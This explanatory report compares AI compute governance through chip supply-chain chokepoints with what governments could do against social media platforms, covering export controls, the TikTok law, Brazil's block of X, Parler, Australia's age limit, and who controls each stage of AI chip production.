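# Hardware supply-chain chokepoints in AI governance, compared with social media

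## What is a hardware chokepoint, and why would a regulator want one?

Artificial intelligence depends on physical equipment. The most capable systems need many thousands of specialized processors, only a few companies can make those processors, and a building full of them can draw as much electricity as a town. Since 2022 the United States has used this dependence as a policy tool, chiefly by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Researchers use the term "compute governance" for the wider idea of governing AI through compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run it. A government that can monitor, ration or limit compute has what might be called a hardware lever. Regulators had no such obvious lever over social media, because platforms ran on ordinary servers that anyone could buy.

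### Chips, data centers and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. A chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer. Most firms that design AI chips own no fab and pay another company to do this. The finished chips go into data centers, warehouse-like buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, where fast cables connect thousands of chips so they can work as a single machine.

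*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an influential argument for compute governance, estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule about AI chips can therefore leave phones, cars and office computers alone.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. To train a model, the computer repeatedly makes predictions about an enormous amount of data, measures its errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference uses most of the total; Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates of between 60 and 90 percent. For a regulator, though, the concentration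 of chips matters more than the total compute. A frontier training run (one that produces a model at the leading edge) needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. A single copy of the finished model may need a few dozen chips or fewer, and they could be almost anywhere. Hardware controls therefore give a regulator much more power over how models are made than over how they are used.

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The same paper puts the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes that a real training run gets 30 percent of that, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take about 67 billion chip-seconds, which is more than 2,000 years on one H100 or about six weeks on 20,000. At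 the paper's assumed rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $100 million.

### What makes a chokepoint

The word "chokepoint" comes from geography. Ships leaving the Persian Gulf must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so whoever can close it has power over them. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* describes how globalization has created similar chokepoints on land, where production and infrastructure are concentrated.

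A government can use a stage in a supply chain as a chokepoint if few firms supply it, buyers have no quick substitute, and the government has authority over the suppliers, either directly or through a cooperative ally. A large market share alone is not enough. Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, gives the example of a country that makes 90 percent of the world's clothing. If that country stopped selling T-shirts to the United States, Americans could start making them. The same share would give the country more leverage if the product took decades to learn to make.

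The general theory of how governments exploit such positions comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). The paper argues that businesses pursuing efficiency tend to route global exchange through a few hubs, which gives the states with jurisdiction over those hubs a power that nobody set out to give them. Those states can watch what passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

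Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages among about 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, which cut Iran's central bank off from the international payment system. Three years later Iran's foreign minister treated lifting that ban as a top priority in the nuclear talks. This is why Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage. Threatening to cut someone off, or offering to reconnect them, can give as much leverage as cutting them off.

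A well-positioned state also needs laws and agencies that can act on the hub, and the willingness to use them. Farrell and Newman's second case, the internet, illustrates this. Facebook, Google and much of the world's data traffic were within reach of American law, and the National Security Agency used this to collect data on a huge scale. But the United States mostly did not cut other countries off, because it had few legal tools for ordering technology companies to do so and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

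The theory has limits that matter for chips. Where many sellers compete, as in oil, there is no single point of control. Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to look for a way around it. When the United States moved in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from global supply chains, the decision appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman also mentioned supply chains only in passing, so applying their argument to AI chips stretches it a little. SWIFT provides a continuing service that it can withdraw overnight, whereas a chip keeps working for whoever has it. Withholding chips limits how many a buyer can add but doesn't affect those it already uses, unless it rents them from a data center that someone else controls.

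### Why compute, rather than data or algorithms

The technical ingredients of an AI model are data, algorithms (the procedures for learning from the data) and compute. A government could in principle try to control any of them, but Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the most promising target, partly because it matters so much. The compute used for notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, and developers kept paying for it because the results were dependable. Researchers had found "scaling laws," regular mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises.

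They also argue that regulating compute is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI data centers are detectable because of their size. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced, which would draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling and is small by 2026 standards. A facility on this scale needs land, permits and a power connection, and it shows up in satellite images, whereas a new training algorithm may exist only in a few files and a few people's memories. The paper acknowledges that a determined builder might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that satellite images do not show whether the machines inside a building are training a model or hosting websites.

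Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and nobody else can use the capacity taken up by one user's calculation. Data and algorithms have neither feature. Once a research paper or dataset is online, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Computer scientists call this the copy problem. The US government ran into it in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

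The inputs to AI differ less in how easily they can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up each one's operations per second, memory and speed of exchanging data with other chips. An inspector can also count the words in a dataset, but the count is a poor measure of their quality, and there is no natural unit for how good an algorithm is. Sastry and colleagues rated data and algorithms as moderately quantifiable and human talent as the hardest input to measure.

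*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-centered policy persists because it suits existing export controls. Officials can regulate something they can count instead of settling the contested question of which uses of AI amount to weaponization. The objection is strongest where a model's danger does not depend on how much compute it took to train. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, yet it outperformed humans at its task. A biological model of similar size could be dangerous, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also cover a lot of harmless work. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this problem and held that compute rules fit best where the risk comes from a small number of very large general models.

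The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated. One company makes most of the world's supply, and it depends on machines that only one other company sells. Nothing comparable constrains the supply of text or ideas. Even nuclear technology, the usual model for controlling a dangerous industry, has more suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, oversees dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited in the paper.

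The paper compares chips and data centers to uranium and enrichment plants, and acknowledges where the comparison fails. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border. More seriously, a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium, while someone who downloads a trained model's weights (the numbers that training produced) has the finished product and can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Controls on compute work before that download, after which regulators again face the problem of copying.

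### Seeing, allocating, enforcing

What would a government do with the lever? Sastry and colleagues grouped the possibilities under three headings: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Some of this can be inferred from public information, since a firm without access to a very large cluster cannot be training a frontier model. A government can also require reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. The paper also considered an international registry that would track each AI chip from factory to owner, and customer checks by cloud companies, which rent out computing power over a network. They already know how many chip-hours each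 customer buys, because they bill for them. This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, with the chipmaker or the cloud company as the hub.

Under allocation, a government changes who gets compute. It can provide compute, as the United States and Britain do when they fund computing for academic researchers, or withhold it, as the export controls do. The paper also floated the stranger idea that governments might buy most new AI chips and release them gradually, much as states manage oil reserves, to slow or speed up the whole field. They might also fund a shared research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Providing access may prove harder than withholding it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that compute is easy to meter and deny, which gives states and companies control over it but also lends it to enclosure, making shared access the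 exception.

Enforcement is the most ambitious use and was the least ready. A regulator could order a cloud company to cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which needs no new technology. Other proposals would build the rule into the chip. A chip might be designed to block high-speed links with more than a set number of others, which would make it useless for the largest training runs. It might need a digital license that expires unless a regulator renews it. Or a very large run might start only after several parties had each supplied a cryptographic key, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons. Such mechanisms would address the problem that a chip keeps working after delivery. Sastry and colleagues called them "highly speculative," and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that policy proposals still assume such measures are technically feasible without demonstrating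 it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* made this case in February 2024, along with many warnings. Spies would want a registry of who owns which chips. A hacker or an oppressive government could gain control of a remote off-switch. Denying chips to a target encourages smuggling and, over time, encourages the target to build its own supply chain. The compute needed to reach any given level of ability also keeps falling. Safety work done during training may not survive a model's release. Researchers stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had made public, with $200 and a single GPU. The paper recommended that governments exempt consumer hardware, review every threshold at least once a year, and keep the strongest controls for harms too large to repair afterwards.

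Readers had some reason to be suspicious of the paper, because several of its nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI developers. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues noted this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper. They called such suspicion healthy and added that "some things are better ungoverned."

Social media had hubs, most of them American companies, and the US government used them for years to monitor people around the world. But social media seems to have lacked a scarce physical input that a government could withhold from a platform, or count to tell when a new platform was coming. Did governments achieve so little because they lacked such an input, or because they chose not to use other powers they had? And how much more can they do with AI, which does have one?

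## What could governments act on when the problem was social media?

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook from a Harvard dormitory in February 2004. He rented the server for $85 a month, according to David Kirkpatrick's history of the company, *The Facebook Effect* (2010). By the end of the year the site had about a million users. Many hosting companies could have rented him a similar machine, and an official looking at it could not have distinguished it from a server running any other website.

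### Ordinary computers in large numbers

Larger internet companies used more of the same sort of equipment. *Web Search for a Planet* (2003), by the Google engineers Luiz Barroso, Jeffrey Dean and Urs Hölzle, describes how Google ran its search engine on clusters of more than 15,000 ordinary PCs, with software that shifted work to another machine whenever one broke down. Google used PCs because they were cheaper. A rack of cheap servers with 176 processors sold for about $278,000, while a single high-end server with eight similar processors sold for about $758,000.

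A social media company could even rent its computers instead of buying them. When Instagram's three engineers described their system in a blog post in December 2011, they were serving more than 14 million users on computers rented from Amazon.

By then Facebook had built its own data center in Prineville, Oregon, with servers of its own design. In April 2011 it published the designs through the new Open Compute Project so that anyone could copy them. Facebook said the site used 38 percent less energy than its existing facilities for the same work and cost 24 percent less. The servers still ran on standard Intel and AMD processors. Facebook's large user base protected it from competitors, so it could safely give its hardware designs away.

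The servers of 2004 to 2012 had some of the properties that Sastry and colleagues saw in AI compute, but in forms that were little use to a regulator. Facebook's Oregon data center, for example, was easy to see, but the company already had more than 500 million users when it opened. In 2004, when a warning might have helped, the only hardware to see was a rented server.

The harm a social media platform does has almost nothing to do with how much computing it uses, so an inspector would have learned little from counting its servers, even though servers are as easy to count as AI chips. A false rumor takes no more computing to deliver than a birthday greeting. The number of users is a better guide to a platform's influence, and European law later tied duties to that number.

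The supply chain for servers was concentrated. By 2012 Intel made more than 90 percent of the processors in standard servers, and the US government had authority over Intel. But banks, hospitals and universities bought the same processors. To keep the processors from one social media platform, the government would have had to track every buyer, reseller and hosting company.

A shortage of servers might not have slowed social media much either. Twitter broke down so often between 2007 and 2010 that its error page became famous, but users put up with the outages and the site kept growing. This is only a rough test, because the main fault was in Twitter's software.

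### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States once restricted exports of general-purpose computers according to their speed, because it feared that adversaries would use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Such controls were fairly simple before the 1990s, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. Japan was the other important supplier, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales, which gave them joint control of a true chokepoint.

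The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and exporters needed a license to sell a machine above a set limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, with countries sorted into four tiers. Sales to the top tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third tier. Sales to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq, were essentially prohibited.

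The government kept raising the threshold. The figures from 1996 onward in this table are those for third-tier countries.

| Date | License required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military buyers, 20,000 for civilian buyers |
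| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is nearly a thousandfold increase in ten years. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that a fixed limit would soon have covered office computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004, the year Facebook launched. Ten years earlier, the United States had required a license for machines a quarter to an eighth as fast.

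Clustering was a more fundamental problem. The rules applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link many slower ones that needed no license. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), called the system "ineffective" for this reason. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the license threshold was 28,000. One computing center in India advertised its own cluster design despite being on the US government's list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programs. Google was using the same technique to search the web cheaply.

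Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had no vendor software and had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. The US government never settled how much this mattered. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer, while the State Department held that clustering had made such computers impossible to control.

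GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) suggests that technology was only part of the reason the export controls collapsed. The White House had justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers of that speed, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. It named ten companies, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change and told officials that foreign competitors would otherwise capture the Chinese market. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply. GAO also pointed out that countries of concern could now buy computers they had struggled to build.

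Signs of this appeared two years earlier. In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000), a GAO official, testified to the Senate that the administration had based its 1999 limits on the speed it expected of computers with four and eight Pentium processors. The administration defended the limits by calling such machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable," terms that no law or regulation defined. Yet most of the supply came from American companies, which had to obey American rules. The administration also accepted that machines in the newly freed range had important military uses, such as designing advanced aircraft and submarine-detecting sensors.

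Enforcement was also poor. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers outside the license rules and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial center in the same town. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license. That computer went back to the United States. But China allowed no inspections of delivered computers until 1998, and by January 2002 American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits.

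In February 2006 the US government replaced MTOPS with a new measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that had needed export licenses with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new limit, 28 of them could be exported to countries such as China and Russia without a license. Facebook opened to the general public seven months after the change. By then the United States had largely stopped restricting exports of the kind of computer a social network needed, even to foreign militaries.

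The episode shows a risk of relying on hardware controls. A limit on computer speed works only while fast machines are rare. Once they become common, the government must raise the limit or control everyone's computers. Sellers also have reason to tell the government that fast machines are common before they are.

### Where governments could intervene

Governments could act on an online service without controlling the hardware. *Internet Points of Control* (2003), by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, lists the points where they could intervene: the source of the data, the source's internet provider, the networks in between, the recipient's provider and the recipient. Early laws targeted the people who published illegal material and those who viewed it. Zittrain saw attention moving to the providers near the viewer, which are local companies and easy to find.

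His example was a Pennsylvania law that let the state's attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet providers to block child pornography. Such blocking can be crude because many websites share a single numerical address, so a provider that blocks one site can block the others too. In 2004, in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, a federal court struck the law down after finding that efforts to block about 400 sites had also cut off more than a million innocent ones.

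Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, also law professors, took the argument further in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), arguing that a government rarely needs to reach a foreign publisher because it can put pressure on companies and people within its own borders. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that it could locate most of them. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could seize. Early in 2001 the company banned such items from its auctions altogether. Goldsmith and Wu held that controls did not have to be perfect, because making forbidden material harder to reach was often sufficient.

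Domain names gave the United States unusual power over websites. Verisign, a company in Virginia, keeps the master list of addresses ending in ".com," so an American court can order it to redirect one even if the owner is abroad. In 2012 the US government seized the gambling site Bodog.com this way, although the owner had registered the name through a Canadian firm. But a site can take a new name under another country's ending, and a phone app can keep working without users typing an address.

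Governments could also act on payment companies. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, after it published American diplomatic cables, and it lost most of its income. Cutting off payments works best against an organization that depends on money from the public, but the big platforms were free to use and earned their revenue from advertisers.

Smartphones created a new point of control, since nearly everyone outside China installs apps through Apple or Google. Both companies were easier to pressure where they had local employees. After Russian authorities threatened to prosecute their staff in the country, both companies removed an app that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team had made to coordinate votes against the ruling party. They removed it in September 2021, as voting began in Russia's parliamentary election.

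So social media did have chokepoints, if the word includes the hubs that carry a service as well as the suppliers that equip it. Four cases show how much governments and companies could do with these chokepoints.

### TikTok, X, Parler and Australia's age limit

The American law against TikTok came closest to denying a platform what it needed to operate. Congress passed it in April 2024 over fears that China's government could use the app, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app in the United States, and hosting companies from supporting it there, unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business. A company that ignored the law risked a fine of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

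The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. TikTok stopped working in the United States the next evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The service returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He then delayed it repeatedly, although the law allowed only one extension, under strict conditions. In January 2026 ByteDance handed the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent.

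The hubs worked as Congress intended, but the president declined to use them. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) called the TikTok law the only act of Congress designed to substantially rein in the social and political effects of platforms, and wrote that Congress seemed "to no longer even acknowledge" it.

In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after refusing to suspend accounts that Alexandre de Moraes, a justice on Brazil's Supreme Court, accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. The closure left the court with no local representative to hold responsible. On August 30 Moraes ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. To pay X's fines, the court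 took money from Starlink's accounts, because X's owner, Elon Musk, also controlled that satellite internet company.

In mid-September X began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, an American company that carries data for many websites, and many Brazilians could use X again. Blocking Cloudflare's addresses would have taken down unrelated sites, the same problem that had undone the Pennsylvania law, so Brazil's telecoms regulator needed Cloudflare's help to separate X's traffic. Soon afterwards X suspended the accounts, named a legal representative and paid 28.6 million reais in fines, and Moraes lifted the block on October 8. The block gave Brazil a bargaining advantage, much as Drezner's account of weaponized interdependence would predict, because X had more than 20 million users there and wanted them back. A service with no business in the country would have had less reason to settle.

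In the clearest case of a platform losing its servers, a private company made the decision. Parler was a social network popular with Trump supporters, and some of its users had encouraged violence around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Within days, Google and Apple removed its app, and Amazon, which rented Parler its servers, stopped hosting it, which took it offline. Parler sued, and on January 21 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to take it back.

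Parler returned on February 15 with a smaller hosting company, and Apple readmitted the app in May after Parler agreed to moderate posts more strictly. Amazon, the world's largest cloud company, and both main app stores had acted at the same time, yet the site was offline for only about five weeks. Suitable machines were plentiful, so Parler spent that time finding a willing host and moving the site. The American government probably could not have taken Parler offline as Amazon did, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to suppress speech but leaves a private company free to choose its customers.

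Australia has tried to control who may use social media. Since December 10, 2025, designated platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million, but children and parents face none. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator. By the rule's first anniversary, Meta alone had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

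Removing accounts has had much less effect on how many children use the platforms. The regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before and after the rule began and again in March and April 2026. According to *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026), the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Some of that use is legal, such as browsing while logged out or through a relative's profile. But half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had not asked them to confirm their age. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a study that found 85 percent of 12-to-15-year-olds still using social media six months after the rule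 took effect.

Enforcement has been slow. In March the regulator, eSafety, flagged Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible action. Two months later its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told senators that it had issued no fines because it must prove systemic failings in court (eSafety, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). In July she told a Senate inquiry that the agency was unlikely to win such cases because it could not compel platforms to hand over key documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). Reddit and a campaign group have also challenged the law in Australia's High Court, which scheduled hearings for November 2026.

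Australia can easily find the social media companies and threaten them with large fines, but it has difficulty seeing what they do. Outsiders have no equivalent of a cloud company's billing records to check how old a platform's users are or how hard the platform has tried to find out.

### Control after launch

In all four cases, the target was a service that already had a large audience, and the intervention affected how people reached it. App stores and blocking orders could not have prevented a platform from being built or revealed that one was coming. Most of the effects were also limited to one country. TikTok kept operating elsewhere when it went offline in the United States, as did X during the Brazilian block. Parler's removal was global but lasted only a short time.

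Acting late is less of a handicap with social media than it might be with AI. A platform is a continuing service, so a block or a new rule can reduce its harm years after launch. The owner can also change the software for every user at once, which a developer cannot do after releasing a model's weights.

Much of the weak record of regulation is therefore the result of governments' own choices. Brazil used ordinary legal powers to make X comply in under six weeks. As Sanders and Schneier point out, European privacy law has changed how American companies handle Europeans' data. Congress has failed to pass a comprehensive equivalent, and it has left in place Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A hardware chokepoint would have given governments earlier warning and a way to slow the industry's growth, but it would not have settled what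 they wanted platforms to do or made American politicians more willing to act.

The contrast between social media and AI has also weakened, because the largest platforms now buy AI chips themselves. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (2018) reports that the company ran its finished models, including those that ranked posts, mainly on ordinary processors. A few years later that was no longer enough. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had bought large numbers of Nvidia GPUs in 2022 to improve recommendations for Reels, its answer to TikTok's short videos. He had doubled the order in case something else needed them, so Meta had chips to spare when the race to build chatbots began.

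A government that withheld AI chips could therefore make a platform's recommendations worse and its advertising less profitable, but it probably could not shut the platform down. Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, by which time it had more than 400 million users. The loss would hurt TikTok more, because software picks the videos in its main feed for each viewer, but ordinary servers can still run a poor recommendation system. Meta has also designed its own chips for ranking posts and advertisements, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but not on the few factories that can produce such chips.

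## Where does the AI chip supply chain narrow, and who controls each point?

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them with software from a few specialist companies. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) prints the design onto silicon, using Dutch, American and Japanese machines. South Korean firms supply most of the memory, which TSMC joins to the processor. Other Taiwanese firms build the result into servers, most of which go to American data centers. A buyer could find another supplier within a year or two at some of these stages, but others have only one supplier, which would probably take a decade to replace.

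### Designing the chip

Nvidia's B200 chip has 208 billion transistors (tiny electrical switches), far too many to arrange by hand. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and design software turns it into a circuit, lays it out and checks that every signal arrives on time. About three-quarters of this software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, an American business that Germany's Siemens bought in 2017. Newcomers would struggle to catch up because the software must model a particular factory's manufacturing process, and the established companies work with TSMC for years before each new process opens. In May 2025 the US government told all three to stop selling to China without a license. It dropped the requirement in July, during trade talks.

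Chip design used to be concentrated in fewer companies. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed it, along with lithography and fabrication, among the steps that a few companies dominate. Nvidia is still far ahead, with $107.6 billion of data-center revenue in one quarter of 2026. But the investor Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that $60.1 billion of that came from "hyperscalers," the biggest cloud and internet companies, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

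Google has gone furthest in designing its own AI chips. Its partner Broadcom helps turn those designs into finished TPUs. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. A capable team can enter this stage quickly. Google designed its first TPU and had it running in data centers within 15 months. Nvidia's best protection is CUDA, the software that most AI developers learned to use with its chips, but a company that runs its own chips in its own data centers can write its own software.

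All these chips still go through the same later stages, so Google depends on TSMC and the memory makers even though it can largely do without Nvidia.

### Printing it on silicon

Chipmakers use machines that project circuit patterns onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and directs it with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss.

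Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It sold 44 in 2024 and fewer than 50 in 2025, each costing roughly $200 million or more. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in volume production until about 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. An imitator would also have to reproduce the work of ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss.

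A factory needs many other machines to deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. The main makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. This stage has more suppliers than lithography, but for some steps only one or two of them sell a suitable machine.

Fabrication takes about four months from bare wafer to shipped chip, including packaging. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. This figure is the relevant one for AI because less advanced factories cannot make competitive AI chips. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simple chips for cars and appliances, was 72.5 percent in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the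 market research firm IDC, expected a 44 percent share for the year under a broader definition of the industry.

A rival needs more than money and machines to catch up with TSMC. A new process produces many faulty chips at first, and engineers reduce the faults by tracing thousands of small causes over many wafers. Customers also design each chip around one factory's rules, so moving to another manufacturer means redoing much of the design. TSMC's first Arizona factory took from 2021 to late 2024 to reach volume production, even though the company was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan.

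Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories. Both had chips from their newest "2-nanometer" processes on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were phone and laptop processors, which are much smaller than AI chips and therefore easier to make without a fault.

### Adding memory and putting the parts together

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a fast processor wastes waiting for data. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thin memory chips and runs thousands of vertical connections through them, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. The manufacturer then places the finished stack right beside the processor.

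Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had only 15 percent a year earlier. Although it was one of the world's largest makers of ordinary memory, its version of the then-current HBM reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025, about 18 months after SK Hynix began mass production. A company without Samsung's factories and experience would need longer.

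The next step, advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries far more wiring than an ordinary circuit board could. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies CoWoS as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025.

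TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to analyst estimates that Epoch AI uses. Zeng reported a target of 125,000. Packaging is about as concentrated as fabrication, but its capacity can grow much faster.

### Servers and clouds

Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and American ones such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble the chips into servers. The work has become more demanding. One of Nvidia's current systems, for example, packs 72 GPUs and thousands of cables into a single liquid-cooled cabinet. Still, there are many assemblers with plants in several countries, and customers can move orders between them.

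At the last stage, cloud companies and other operators install and run the servers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Hundreds of smaller companies also rent out AI chips. A university or start-up can switch providers in weeks, but very few operators can supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading AI developer wants.

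The table lists the stages roughly by how hard their suppliers are to replace, hardest first. The replacement times are rough estimates, based on how long new factories take to build and how long earlier entrants took to catch up. They assume a well-funded buyer that has lost access to the current leaders.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Recent share or output | Rough time to replace | Governments with authority |
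|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent; fewer than 50 machines in 2025 | 10 years or more | Netherlands; US, through American parts |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) far behind | TSMC about 90 percent | 5 to 10 years | Taiwan; US, through American machines |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US, German-owned) | About three-quarters between them | 5 to 10 years | US; Germany in part |
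| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Applied Materials, the largest, sold about $28 billion in fiscal 2025 | 3 to 10 years, depending on the machine | US, Japan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50, 33 and 18 percent, second quarter of 2026 | 3 to 5 years | South Korea, US |
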